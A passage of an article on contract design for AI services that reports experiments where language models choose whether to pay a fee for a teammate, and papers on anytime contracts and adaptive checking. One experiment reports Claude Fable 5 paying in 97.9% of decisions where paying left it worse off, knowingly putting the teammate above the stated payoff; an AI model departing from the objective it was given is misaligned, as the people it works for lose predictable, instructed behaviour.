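With a fee of 0.10, the model should pay once its share reaches 0.45. Paying can be worthwhile for the team at much lower shares, as long as the total cost is less than 1.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine different fees. Three of them switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. This is how often they paid near the breakpoint:

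| Model | Share 0.05 below the breakpoint | At the breakpoint | 0.05 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | Almost 100% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, paid more than half the time at every share and fee tested. Fable paid in 97.9% of the decisions in which paying would leave it worse off. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misunderstood them, and in its explanations it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the teammate. Opus departed from its best response more often than its small average error suggests. It paid in 46% of all the decisions in which it stood to lose, compared with 15% of those just below the breakpoint.

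A model's behavior in this version does not predict its behavior in a slightly different one. When no script controlled the teammate, Fable paid in 56% of games with no fee, 6% with a fee of 0.15, and none with a fee of 0.40. In that version, GPT-5.6 Sol still paid 99% of the time at a fee of 0.15 and largely stopped only at 0.40.

The experiment shows that some models follow a stated payoff about as precisely as the agent in the theory, while the choices of others also depend on something else. It doesn't show that effort is costly for the models, because the fee was a number in the instructions and the model used no more computation when it paid the fee.

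To get closer to their own theory, Sreenivas and Larson let a language model make the provider's decisions. They told it the two Llama models' costs, the current share and the results of its last 20 decisions, and instructed it to maximize profit. They tested three such controllers, each much larger than the Llama models it managed, for 220 rounds. All three chose the larger Llama model more often as the share rose, and chose it nearly always by around the predicted switch. Two, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B, chose it too often below the switch.

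All three controllers set the token budget too low, and their budgets stopped growing once the share had passed the point where the provider switches models. The buyer would therefore get lower quality than the theory predicts, even when the provider runs the model she wants. The comparison also leaves out the tokens the controllers themselves use in each round.

### Paying by statistical test, and checking only when needed

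Some companies already sell AI services by results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite 2026 guidance from Amazon that suggests paying for automated recruitment by the number of candidates successfully screened and the number hired. Paying a fixed amount per success is a linear contract if every success is worth the same to the buyer. For a single task that is worth nothing if it fails, such a payment is the best contract of any kind.

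*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can fail when the buyer can leave at any time. Suppose she wants one hard problem solved and will stop as soon as she has a solution. The provider then receives one payment however many attempts it makes, so it prefers the model with the lowest cost per success. In data from a public leaderboard of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. A success costs 44.3 on average with Opus and 16.1 with Sonnet, so the provider saves about 28 by running Sonnet. Raising the payment doesn't remove this incentive, because the provider collects the same payment with either model.

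For a fixed number of tasks, the cheapest way to motivate the provider would be to pay only for an unbroken run of successes. But if the buyer leaves after the first failure, that failure has always broken the run by the time she settles the bill, so she owes nothing. A provider that expects this will run the cheapest model from the start.

Velasevic and colleagues propose paying according to a statistical test that remains valid whenever the buyer stops. The test compares how likely the full record of results would be with each model. A success is 1.22 times as likely with Opus as with Sonnet, and a failure is 0.78 times as likely. Seven successes in ten attempts are about 1.9 times as likely with Opus, which is weak evidence that the provider used it. The researchers prove that a contract based on a scaled version of this test has the smallest maximum payment of all contracts that make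 using the better model worthwhile for the provider whenever the buyer stops. That maximum is larger when the better model costs more or when the two models' results are harder to tell apart. The exact contract requires knowing how often each model succeeds, but the researchers also give an approximation that uses only the observed results.

All of these contracts need someone to judge the answers, and a good judge can be expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who sees a free but crude signal before she decides whether to pay for a proper evaluation. The data came from three OpenAI models that answered the same 805 prompts. The crude signal was whether an answer had more than 250 characters, and the proper evaluation compared the answer with a reference answer from another model. An answer that beat the reference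 was worth $2 to the buyer.

Their best contract evaluates only the short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that beats the reference, nothing for one that doesn't, and $0.03 for any long answer. These payments make the provider run GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The buyer gets $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt its checks to length. Length is informative because of a quirk in the data, where GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. A provider that knew the rule could presumably change the length of its answers, which the contract model doesn't allow for.

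The cost of checking can also cancel the whole benefit of a deal. In one example by Saig and colleagues, the better model costs the provider 1 and produces a reward of 2, the cheap model costs nothing and produces nothing, and only a check that costs 1 can tell them apart. The buyer has to spend 1 on the check and 1 on the payment, so she gains nothing. In theory she could save by checking at random, because the provider responds the same way if she checks half as often and doubles the payment. She could continue this until checking cost her almost nothing, but the provider would then almost never be paid, and she would have to be able to afford a very large payment on the rare occasions when it was due.
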